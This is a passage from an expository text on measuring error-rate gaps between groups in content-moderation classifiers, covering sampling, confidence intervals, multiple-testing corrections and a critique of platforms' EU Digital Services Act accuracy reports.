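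### When selection bias defeats the comparison

Both kinds of comparison can fail if the way posts entered the dataset depended on the group. Suppose half the attacks on each of two groups are blatant and half are coded, and the model misses 10% of the blatant ones and 60% of the coded ones. The true false negative rate is 35% for both groups. Suppose also that the dataset contains only attacks that users reported. Members of the first group report 80% of blatant attacks and 20% of coded ones, while members of the second report both types equally often. The measured rates are then 20% for the first group and 35% for the second, although the model protects them equally well. Reweighting by type of attack would remove this gap, but only if someone had recorded the type.

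Reweighting by wording can't help when selection depends on both the group and whether the post is harmful. Imagine 1,000 posts with the same wording in each group, half of them harmful in context. The dataset includes 80% of the benign posts from both groups, 50% of the harmful posts from group A, and only 25% of the harmful posts from group B, whose members seldom report abuse. Pfohl and colleagues used these selection rates in a simulation. Harmful posts then make up 250 of the 650 posts from group A, or 38%, and 125 of the 525 from group B, or 24%. The correct score of 0.5 would look too high for both groups, and more so for group B. A model trained on this dataset with access to group membership would learn scores of 0.38 and 0.24. It would pass every calibration check on the dataset while underestimating the danger to both groups, especially group B. Reweighting by wording would not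 correct these scores, because the wording is already the same in both groups.

Some kinds of selection do less damage. If selection depends only on the text or the group, the best model that sees both remains calibrated on the full traffic. If selection depends only on whether a post is harmful, that model's scores are wrong on the full traffic, but a given score still means the same thing in every group. The dataset alone can't show which kind of selection produced it, so an evaluator needs labels for a random sample of each group's posts, including those that nobody reported.

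## How many labelled items each rate needs

A random sample of a group's posts avoids selection bias, but it can contain enough posts to measure one rate well and too few to measure another. The false positive rate (FPR) uses only benign posts, the false negative rate (FNR) only harmful ones, and precision only flagged ones.

### The cost of rare harm

Labellers have to read about 2,000 randomly sampled posts to find 400 harmful ones at a base rate of 20%, 8,000 at 5% and 80,000 at 0.5%. With 400 harmful posts, a measured FNR of 20% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or about four percentage points either way. If evaluators repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

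The next table gives 95% intervals from 2,000 random posts for a model with the same error rates as model Y (an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5%).

| Base rate | Harmful posts in the sample | Interval for FNR | Interval for FPR | Interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 16–24% | 4–6% | 76–84% |
| 5% | 100 | 13–29% | 4–6% | 39–53% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 6–51% | 4–6% | 4–14% |

As harmful content gets rarer, the confidence interval for the false negative rate (FNR) widens quickly, while the interval for the false positive rate (FPR) hardly changes. With the 32 hateful tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' large Portuguese sample, an FNR of 20% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

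Precision needs the fewest labelled items of the three, because evaluators can sample flagged posts directly. Labelling 400 of them gives a margin of error of five percentage points or less, whatever the base rate. An operator on a tight budget therefore has a reason to publish precision and leave out the FNR.

### Detecting a gap between groups

Comparing two groups takes more labels than measuring one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of items, n, needed to detect a gap of a given size:

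n = [2.8 × (σA + σB) / gap]²

For the FNR, σ = √[FNR × (1 − FNR) / p]

For the FPR, σ = √[FPR × (1 − FPR) / (1 − p)]

Here p is the group's base rate. The 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the true FNR is 20% in group A and 25% in group B, then σ is 0.89 for A and 1.94 for B, and the evaluators need about 25,000 labelled posts. To detect an equally large gap in the FPR, between 5% and 10%, they need about 950.

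The formula assumes that evaluators divide the labels between the groups in proportion to σ. In the FNR example, 68% of the posts should come from group B, where harmful posts are rarer.

Halving the gap you want to detect roughly quadruples the sample you need. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts income, comparing white and Black Americans. Detecting an 11-point gap in the true positive rate required 1,379 people, while detecting a three-point gap in the true negative rate required 6,540.

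Failing to detect a gap doesn't show that there isn't one. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers auditing their own models might reverse the test, so that they must produce evidence that the gap is below a tolerance. This test is hard to pass. If a model missed exactly 20% of 400 harmful posts in each group, the measured gap would be zero, but the margin of error would be 5.5 points, so the evaluators still couldn't rule out a gap of five points.

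### The audit of a TikTok classifier

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited MTikGuard, a published research model that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. They rebuilt the model from its description, ran it on 790 test clips and grouped the clips by detected language.

| Language | Clips | Benign clips | Wrongly flagged | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
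| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6.0–15.9% |
| English | 234 | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3.4–20.3% |
| Not detected | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7–44.8% |

About three quarters of the test clips are harmful, so here the FPR is the rate with too little data. The largest FPR gap is 8 points, between English clips and those with no detected language. The model would fail a five-point tolerance applied to the raw figures. But Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.59, meaning that if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this extreme 59% of the time. Only 12 harmless clips had no detected language, and one fewer wrong flag among them would have lowered that group's FPR to 8.3%, slightly below the English rate.

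Subasi and Chudziak estimate that their test had a power of about 11%, but that figure assumes the true gap equals the measured one, so it adds little to the p-value. More usefully, they also calculate that the test would reach 80% power only if the true gap were about 36 to 41 points. The null result is therefore evidence against a very large gap, but it provides almost no evidence about whether there is a moderate one. Combining the two groups' intervals by a standard method gives a range for the gap from 9 points in one direction to 37 in the other. Even between Vietnamese and English, the gap could be around 10 points in either direction.

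Subasi and Chudziak also tested earlier stages of the pipeline, where they could use all 790 clips. The model joins a clip's speech transcript to its on-screen text and keeps only the first 64 word pieces, the units it processes. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text and the median English clip kept 76.2%. The difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.042 after correction for several comparisons).

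They attribute this to Vietnamese needing 6.9% more word pieces per character, but that can't be the whole cause. For a clip over the limit, 6.9% more pieces would lower the share kept only from 76% to about 71%. Longer Vietnamese texts may account for much of the rest. Subasi and Chudziak treat the amount of text as equal because the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.18), but a non-significant difference doesn't prove equality, and neither does their FPR result.

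A simple classifier could also recover a clip's language group from the model's internal representation of the text, but not from its representation of the video. This is unsurprising for a model that reads both languages, and it isn't evidence of unequal treatment. The text lost to the length limit may also matter little to the decisions, because when the researchers removed either the transcript or the on-screen text entirely, no group's error rate moved by more than about two points. They did not retrain the model with a longer limit, which would test this directly.

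### Intervals for small counts

The simple margin of error used for the 400 harmful posts fails when counts are small or rates are near zero. In the TikTok audit, the model missed none of the 62 harmful clips with no detected language. The simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never miss one. Wang, in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, recommends the Wilson interval instead. For a measured rate r among n items, it is

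[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 0% to 5.8% for 0 out of 62, and the table's 4.7% to 44.8% for 2 out of 12.

Evaluators should also calculate an interval for the gap between groups, because comparing the groups' separate intervals can mislead. Suppose a model misses 20% of 400 harmful posts in one group and 26% of 400 in another. The separate intervals overlap, at roughly 16–24% and 22–30%, but the interval for the gap is 0.2 to 11.8 percentage points, which excludes zero.

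These formulas assume the items are independent. If 200 of a group's 400 harmful posts are copies of one message from a coordinated raid, the model probably catches all of the copies or none, and the sample contains much less information than 400 independent posts would. The same applies to template tests, where one sentence appears with many groups' names. Wang advises resampling whole templates or users, instead of single rows, when calculating the interval.

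For very small groups, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian method whenever any of the four counts in a comparison is below 30. The method's default starting assumption has the same effect on each group's rate as adding one flagged and one passed item. The two wrong flags among 12 clips would become three among 14, or 21%. The drawback is that this assumption noticeably affects the estimate when data are scarcest.

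Ferrara and colleagues mainly study gaps in how often groups receive a favourable decision, but their method also covers error rates. In one experiment, they split COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 different ways. The gap for one small group exceeded a fixed ten-point limit in about half the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence of a gap. They also calculate when a group is too small to test. If 90% of people overall receive an unfavourable decision, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member receives an unfavourable decision.

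### Sampling by score and weighting back

Labellers can find harmful posts faster if they read more of the posts with high scores. The sample then contains too many of those posts, so each labelled post needs a weight equal to the number of posts it represents. Suppose group B has a million posts and model Y flags 87,500 of them. The evaluators divide the unflagged posts into those scoring just below the threshold and those scoring well below it, then label a random sample from each part.

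| Part of group B's posts | Posts | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87,500 | 350 | 160 | 250 | 40,000 |
| Passed, just below the threshold | 112,500 | 1,500 | 120 | 75 | 9,000 |
| Passed, well below the threshold | 800,000 | 1,600 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |

1. The weight is the number of posts in a part divided by the number labelled, for example 112,500 / 1,500 = 75.
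2. Multiplying the harmful posts found by the weight gives the estimated harmful posts in that part.
3. The model missed an estimated 9,000 + 1,000 = 10,000 harmful posts.
4. The group has an estimated 50,000 harmful posts in all, so the FNR is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%.

Without the weights, the evaluators would count 122 missed posts among 282 harmful ones and report an FNR of 43%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points with 3,450 labels. Simple random sampling would need about 8,600 labels for the same margin.

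The last row is the weak point, because each harmful post found there stands for 500. If labellers mislabelled four benign posts there as harmful, the estimated FNR would rise to 23%, so a second person should check every harmful label in that part. Leaving the part out would be worse, because the FNR would then never include the coded attacks that a model scores lowest. The estimate is also slightly biased because it divides one estimated number by another, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out.

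Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this kind of sampling on Civil Comments with a crude keyword filter. The best designs cut the number of labels needed by up to half, while the worst did no better than random sampling. The paper recommends labelling a small pilot sample in each score band, then putting most of the remaining labels in the bands where the pilot results vary most. The 4.1% it reports as the "false negative rate" is the share of passed comments that are toxic, which is the false omission rate. The filter caught only a third of toxic comments, so its actual false negative rate was about 67%.

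The saving can be larger when the model rarely errs. In a simulation where recall was 95%, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) cut the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 by sampling equally from ten score bands.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system measures the share of views that go to violating content, not the FNR, but the sampling problem is the same. Using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

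Favouring high scores too strongly widens the intervals. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made them 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights and dominated the result. Evaluators can detect this problem with the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). With fourth-power sampling, it fell to about 1% of the number of items labelled.

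A biased score makes the weighted estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide which posts are harmful. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated score worse at separating harmful from benign items, the intervals widened by up to 63%. So a group whose dialect the model handles badly will need more labels than other groups for the same margin of error.

### Correcting for many comparisons

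Twenty groups with three rates each make 60 comparisons. If the model treated every group identically, tests at the 5% level would still find three statistically significant differences on average.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, for example to 10%. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.10 × k/m, and counts the gaps with the k smallest p-values as real. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, Holm's method counts two gaps as real and Benjamini–Hochberg counts four.

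*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) sets a stricter standard for certifying that groups are well served than for flagging groups to investigate. An evaluator who certifies groups should limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, because a false assurance does more damage than a needless investigation. The looser standard for flagging seems sensible for moderation, where someone can read more of a flagged group's posts before changing the model.

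Cherian and Candès applied the looser standard to COMPAS, testing whether each of 48 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age had an FPR at least five points above average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 and found that the high FPR for Black defendants was concentrated among the young, two patterns that a comparison by race alone would have missed.

For certificates, bootstrapping accounts for the overlap between groups. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculates every group's result from the same draw. If a post mentions both women and Muslims, both groups' rates therefore change together. Treating the tests as unrelated would make the correction for multiple testing stricter than necessary.

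Even so, the method certifies few groups when the sample is small. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, it certified 15% of the qualifying groups with 100 items in total and 71% with 1,600.

### Pooling across overlapping groups

Groups shrink quickly when evaluators combine categories. A sample might contain hundreds of attacks on women and hundreds of harmful posts in Turkish, but only ten attacks on women in Turkish. A regression can use the larger groups to improve the estimate for the small one. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that this method gives reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and is considerably more accurate than analysing each group separately.

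However, pooling can hide a fault specific to one combination of groups. Suppose the model misses five of the ten attacks on women in Turkish, while the larger groups suggest an FNR of 20%. If the regression gives that figure the weight of 20 posts, the pooled estimate is (5 + 4) / (10 + 20), or 30%. That is a better estimate than the raw 50% if the five misses were bad luck, but much too low if the model doesn't recognise Turkish insults aimed at women. Evaluators should publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimate, and label more posts from that group before deciding between the two explanations. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable? (2026)* notes that most statistical methods for fairness audits provide an interval or test but don't specify when to collect more data, monitor the gap or change the model.

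## What regulators require and what companies publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish how accurate their automated moderation is. The reporting rules set no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups, so Chouldechova's theorem doesn't prevent any platform from complying. Readers will find it harder to work out which fraction a platform means by "accuracy" and what content it tested.

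### What companies reported before the common template

Since February 2024, all but small companies that host or transmit users' content in the EU have had to report on their moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by each of the EU's 24 official languages.

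At first companies chose their own measures. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, has a different one for almost every service:

| Service | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 88% | Share of automated decisions that human raters judged correct, in a random sample of contributions |
| Search | About 99% | Typical precision of automated spam detection |
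| Ads | 0.17% | Share of fully automated decisions that human reviewers overturned |
| Play | Under 1% | Share of automated actions against apps that Google reversed on appeal |
| Shopping | Under 0.05% | Share of automated actions that Google overturned on appeal |
| YouTube | 0.14–0.15% | Share of video views that went to content breaking the rules, in the second quarter |

The share of appealed decisions that are overturned can be a very poor guide to precision. On Google Shopping, owners appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, and Google overturned 71% of those whose appeals it closed in the period. Precision was above 99.9% if every unappealed action was right, but 29% if unappealed actions were wrong as often as appealed ones. It was probably much nearer the first figure, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but this can't be checked from the report. TikTok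 (2023) also relied on appeals, calling their outcomes the relevant measure of its automated moderation.

YouTube's violative view rate measures viewers' exposure to harmful videos. It rose from 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in the second. Google treats it as a good indication of how well its automated systems protect people, but it would also rise if users uploaded more harmful videos, even if the systems worked as well as before.

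Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives two measures of removal accuracy. Enforcement precision, Meta's term for the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of all content. Both can be true because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of everything people posted.

### What the template asks for

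Since July 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to use its common template. The template has fields for accuracy, precision and recall, which the largest platforms must fill in for each official language as well as overall. Platforms must also explain how they calculated the figures.

The regulation requires the three figures "for automatically removed content" but gives no formulas. Removed content contains no missed posts, so under a literal reading, recall would always be 100% and accuracy would equal precision. To measure recall properly, a platform has to label some of the posts it left up, and the regulation doesn't specify how to sample them.

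Groups defined by something other than language get much less attention. Platforms should describe how errors vary between demographic categories "where possible", and false positive and false negative rates appear only in a list of eight indicators that platforms may discuss. A platform can therefore comply without reporting anything about who wrote the posts or whom the posts attacked.

Even the regulation's rule for sorting items by language doesn't settle how to classify benign items in more than one language. A video with German speech and English subtitles counts as English if only the subtitles break the rules. A benign video has no rule-breaking part to determine its language, but calculating a false positive rate for English requires knowing which benign items count as English.

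The template also requires a measure of users' exposure to harmful content, such as its share of views. This measure helps assess harm, but it can't replace a base rate in the formulas for precision, because a harmful post that the platform removes within a minute may get no views.

### Recovering the error table

If accuracy, precision and recall come from the same test set, they determine every other rate. The base rate is

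Base rate = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

The formula divides the number of errors per item by the number of errors per harmful item, counting both missed posts and wrong flags. For model Y in group B, accuracy is 94.25%, precision is 45.7% and recall is 80%, so the formula gives 0.0575 / (0.20 + 0.95), or 5%, which is the correct share of harmful items. Chouldechova's identity then gives the false positive rate.

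So a platform that fills in the template correctly and to enough decimal places has in effect published, for every official language, its false negative rate, false positive rate and the base rate of its test set.

### The first harmonised reports

The first reports in the new format came out in February 2026. Accuracy is much harder to compare across platforms than the volume of moderation decisions, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives as an example of what people can now easily compare.

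In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the files of eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025. The table gives the overall figures they found, then the base rate and false positive rate that the formulas imply. The ranges allow for rounding, assuming that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Snapchat rounded to whole percentages, as their figures suggest.

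| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less | Under 0.03% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% | Under 0.05% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% | 0.05–0.25% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% | 7–21% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95–98% | At least 42% |
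| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 74–76% | 0.6% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 0.0003% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% | 5.5% |

Trujillo and colleagues describe most of the reported performance as near-perfect, with recall as the main exception. But the platforms seem not to have measured the same thing, since the reported figures imply that harmful items make up about 1% of YouTube's test set for users' content, three quarters of X's and nearly all of TikTok's.

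This matters most for precision, which rises with the base rate. X reports a precision of 99.8% and YouTube 86%, but that gap alone doesn't show that X is more careful about wrongful removals. If X's system kept the same error rates on content with YouTube's base rate of 1.1%, its precision would be about 65%, or higher if the benign items in X's test were mostly borderline posts.

Accuracy is even less informative. YouTube's automated system for users' content misses 99.85% of harmful items and still has an accuracy of 98.92%. A system that never flagged anything would score the same to two decimal places. (YouTube's file gave ranges instead of single values, so its results are approximate.)

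YouTube's recall may be low because of how it counts automated removals, not because it leaves almost all harmful videos up. Google reported in 2025 that automated systems first detect the vast majority of the videos YouTube acts on, and that human moderators may then check them. If YouTube counted only removals without human involvement as automated, its recall could be tiny even if its detection works well. Measuring how much harm the platform misses would require the recall of the whole process, including human review.

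Facebook's automated systems miss 48% of harmful content, and this figure also doesn't show users how much of that human moderators catch. Facebook's accuracy is rounded to 100%, which puts only an upper limit on the base rate of harmful content. The base rate could be 1% or 0.1%, and with a recall of 52%, the systems would miss ten times as many harmful posts at the higher rate for the same total number of posts.

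Instagram's precision is 97% for automated moderation in the EU, while Meta's worldwide report gives "more than 87%" for removals over an overlapping period. Anyone quoting Instagram's precision needs to say which scope it covers.

### TikTok's 97.6% and Snapchat's impossible figures

TikTok's precision of 97.6% appears to be precision in the usual sense. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as reporting "97.6% of automated enforcement decisions being confirmed as correct", which matches the figure in the harmonised file. So by TikTok's count, 2.4% of these decisions were wrong.

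TikTok's recall figure is more doubtful. The file gives recall as 93.8%, which is also the share of all violating content that TikTok said its automated systems acted on without human review. If these are the same number, TikTok's "recall" is probably the share of the violations it found that automated systems handled. The other 6.2% would be posts that human moderators handled, and harmful posts that nobody found would not be counted.

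Suppose automated systems remove 938 harmful posts, moderators remove 62, and another 1,000 stay up unnoticed. TikTok could report a recall of 93.8%, even though the automated systems caught only 47% of the harmful posts. If TikTok calculates recall this way, readers can't calculate the false negative rate from the file.

The accuracy figure supports this interpretation. For a given precision and recall, accuracy is lowest when the test set contains no benign posts that the model correctly passed:

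Lowest possible accuracy = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

For TikTok this is 91.7%, and the reported accuracy is 91.8%. The test set must therefore have consisted almost entirely of violations and wrongful removals, with almost no benign posts that the system left alone. That also explains the implied false positive rate of at least 42%. The rate can't apply to ordinary uploads, because a platform that removed two in five harmless videos would quickly lose most of its users.

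In *Digital Services Act* (2025), a post about the first half of 2025, TikTok claimed an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% without defining it. The reported rate fell to 91.8% in the next six months, more likely because the definition changed than because accuracy suddenly declined. TikTok's count of removed content also rose from about 27.8 million to about 112 million between the two periods, so the company may have changed what it counts as well.

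The same formula shows an error in Snapchat's figures. With a recall of 95%, the system catches 95 of every 100 harmful items and misses 5. With a precision of 94%, it also wrongly flags about 6 harmless items. It is therefore right about 95 of these 106 items, or 90%. Any other items in the test set would be harmless ones it correctly left unflagged, so its accuracy must be at least 90%. Snapchat reported 84%, and rounding can't explain the difference.

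One possible cause is that Snapchat measured the three rates on different samples. Another is that it averaged each rate over several classifiers or countries, since such averages may not be consistent with a single error table. Snap published a second version of its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) on 1 April, so anyone reusing the figures should record which version they come from.

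### Languages, countries and Google Maps

The breakdown by language is the part of the duty that most concerns groups, and half of the eight platforms didn't provide it. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. (Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, which they elsewhere list as reporting by country.)

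Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content, so it used countries as a stand-in. Language is hard to track on a service built around images, but figures by country can obscure the gaps between languages that the law is meant to reveal. Suppose a model misses 10% of harmful posts in Dutch and 40% of those in French. If 60% of Belgium's harmful posts are in Dutch and the rest in French, Belgium's false negative rate is 22%, which doesn't show either community how well the model protects it.

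Google Maps had already published a language breakdown in August 2025, six months before the first harmonised reports. Human raters judged a random sample of contributions, and Google gave a 95% interval for each language:

| Language | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 94% | 89–97% |
| English | 93% | 87–96% |
| French | 88% | 81–92% |
| Icelandic | 80% | 73–86% |
| Irish | 76% | 69–83% |
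| Maltese | 72% | 64–79% |

This is better than what most of the harmonised files do, because readers can see that the gap between Norwegian and Maltese is too large to be chance. Different base rates are also unlikely to explain all of it. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of benign contributions and missed 50% of harmful ones in both languages, the base rates would have to differ by 49 percentage points to produce a 22-point gap in accuracy.

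But accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error Maltese speakers face. If 10% of Maltese contributions break the rules, missed violations can account for at most 10 of the 28 points of error. The system must then wrongly block at least 18% of all contributions, or 20% of the benign ones. If 30% break the rules, the system could have the same accuracy while wrongly blocking nothing and missing 93% of violations. It would need a more lenient filter in the first case and a stricter one in the second.

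The intervals imply about 140 labelled items per language, which is too few to measure both error rates well. At a base rate of 10%, a random sample of that size would contain only about 14 violations.

The labels may also be less reliable in some languages. Google listed no moderators reviewing Maps content in Maltese or Irish, compared with 36 in French, and according to its report, moderators may use translation tools. If the raters also worked from translations, some of the 28% could be their mistakes rather than the system's. A shortage of moderators doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Google also listed none for Bulgarian, where accuracy was 88%.

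### Which decisions the figures cover

To interpret the accuracy of "automated" moderation, readers have to know which decisions a platform counts as automated. Trujillo and colleagues checked this against the Transparency Database, a public EU record in which platforms must log each moderation decision with its reasons. They compared the reports with 630 million entries from the same six months and found large disagreements:

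- Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but recorded no decision in the database as fully automated.
- Pinterest recorded 99% of its decisions as only partly automated, while its report gave very high levels of full automation.
- X recorded almost everything as manual, even though it had apparently acted on the posts almost as soon as users created them.

The totals often disagreed as well. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on users' content on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contained 0.17 million. LinkedIn's corresponding totals were 4.01 million and 0.15 million. Facebook's were close, at 172 million and 184 million. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that some companies may use partly separate processes for the two systems.

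These disagreements make it unclear which decisions are in the denominator of the published precision, but they don't show that the figure is wrong. If a platform counts only its most confident decisions as automated, its precision will look high and its recall low. If it also counts cases where a moderator confirmed the model's flag, precision will partly measure the moderator's work.

Trujillo and colleagues also scored the quality of each report from 1 to 5. Overall scores ranged from 3.5 for YouTube to 4.67 for Facebook, Instagram and X. The scores mostly concern parts of the reports other than the accuracy figures, such as whether the counts of actions agree, so a high score doesn't mean the accuracy figures are reliable. X got full marks for completeness despite covering only seven languages, and Snapchat got full marks for consistency although its accuracy, precision and recall can't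 all be true of one test set.

They recommend that software check every report against the template before publication. It would be easy to add a test of whether accuracy is at least the lowest value possible given the precision and recall, and this test would have caught Snapchat's error.

Even if every figure were correct, an overall rate can hide errors in small policy areas because it combines areas of very different sizes. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 19.3 million automated removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Spam accounted for 56% of them and hateful conduct for 2.3%. If half of the automated removals for hateful conduct were wrong, overall precision would fall by only 1.2 percentage points.

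The use of automation also varies by policy area. Automated systems made 99% of Facebook's spam removals, 49% of its hateful conduct removals and 11% of its violence and incitement removals. A model could therefore have very high overall precision in a language because spam is easy to recognise, while wrongly removing much of the political argument in that language. The regulation requires separate rows for each type of moderation system, which would reveal this problem if a platform used different classifiers for spam and hate. It doesn't require separate rows for each policy area, so a platform with one classifier for everything could comply without revealing the problem.

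## Drawing up the report and deciding which gap counts as a failure

Under the European rules, a platform can publish error rates for 24 languages without saying how large a gap between them would be a problem. To be able to say that a model failed, an evaluator has to decide which gap matters, and how large it must be to count as a failure, before seeing any results. That decision depends on what happens to a flagged item and who suffers from each kind of mistake.

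The usual starting point is the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommends listing the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the false omission rate and the false discovery rate (one minus precision), and explaining which the developers prioritised and why. Its example card for a smile detector does most of this, with results by age and gender, 95% intervals and a stated threshold. The card also shows why one rate isn't enough, since the detector missed more smiles among men than among women, but its "smiling" labels were most often wrong for older men.

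Their other example, a card for Perspective's toxicity model, reports only pinned AUC, which Borkan and colleagues later showed depends on the base rate. Readers can't work out from the card how many harmless comments about gay people a website would remove. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the person who fills it in, and they doubt that any standard format will soon prevent misleading presentation. A fixed procedure can at least make misleading presentation easier to detect.

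### The order of work

1. State what happens to a flagged item and who bears each kind of error.
2. Choose groupings that match those people, and state the policy and the source of the test items.
3. Name the headline rate, the gap that will count as a failure, its size and the reason for it.
4. Label the items, and have experts check some of the labels in each group.
5. Fill in the same table for every group.
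6. Write beside the headline figure what it leaves out.

Bakalar and colleagues start in much the same way. They list the harms and benefits for each group, decide how to trade them off, and only then measure whether the system makes that tradeoff. They also separate the fairness of a policy from the fairness of its implementation, which matters because the table in step 5 covers only implementation. If a policy bans a slur with no exception for members of the group who have reclaimed it, the labels will mark their friendly uses as violations, and a model that removes all of them will have a perfect score.

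For step 2, Mitchell and colleagues suggest using test data that match real use and also include harder cases. Evaluators should report results for the two kinds separately, since adding hard cases for one group raises that group's error rates. In Wang and Song's tests, for example, reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of one model's 13 wrong flags on statements about Black people. Evaluators should also report how many items of each kind every group has.

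The report should also include a row for items that fit no group. Subasi and Chudziak kept the 74 TikTok clips whose language their software couldn't identify, because dropping them could have hidden a problem with those clips.

### Naming the gap before testing

Subasi and Chudziak are unusual in stating a failure criterion. They count a gap between languages as real only if it is at least five percentage points and statistically significant after Holm's correction. Their eight-point gap in false positive rates didn't qualify because it wasn't significant after the correction.

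The easiest way to pass such a criterion is to test very little. It works better with three outcomes. The model fails if the whole interval for the gap lies above the limit and passes if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is "not enough data", and the evaluator has to label more items. The TikTok classifier's result would be "not enough data".

The largest acceptable gap between groups is a judgement, so the report should give a reason for it that readers can dispute. An operator that removes posts automatically might decide that harmless posts in one language should be at most twice as likely to be removed as those in another, because speakers who lose more than that may stop posting. The operator should also cap the share of harmless posts removed in every language, for example at 3%. Otherwise it could meet the limit on the gap by removing more harmless posts from the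 better-served group.

An operator can use Chouldechova's theorem to check whether a criterion is possible to meet. Suppose two groups have base rates of 20% and 5%, and the operator demands equal precision, equal false negative rates and false positive rates that differ by less than a factor of two. The first two demands force the false positive rates to differ by a factor of 4.75, so no model with any wrong flags could pass.

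The evaluator has to fix the method in advance, as well as the limit. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) calculated the gap in equalised odds for single trained models under 28 evaluation strategies, and the gap changed substantially although the models did not. Reweighting allows similar freedom, because an evaluator who tries enough ways of adjusting for content may find one that removes the gap. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating why the groups' data are thought to differ. Evaluators who do this before testing also commit themselves to one adjustment.

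### The completed report for models X and Y

Suppose groups A and B are posts in two languages on a platform that automatically removes any post the model flags. Evaluators have labelled a random sample of 10,000 posts in each language. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Language A, both models | Language B, model X | Language B, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 1,600 | 400 | 400 |
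| Harmful and missed | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Benign and flagged | 400 | 100 | 475 |
| Benign and passed | 7,600 | 9,400 | 9,025 |
| Base rate, from the random sample | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 5% (4.5–5.5%) | 1.05% (0.87–1.28%) | 5% (4.6–5.5%) |
| False negative rate | 20% (18.3–21.8%) | 20% (16.7–23.7%) | 20% (16.7–23.7%) |
| Precision | 80% (78.2–81.7%) | 80% (76.3–83.3%) | 45.7% (42.4–49.0%) |
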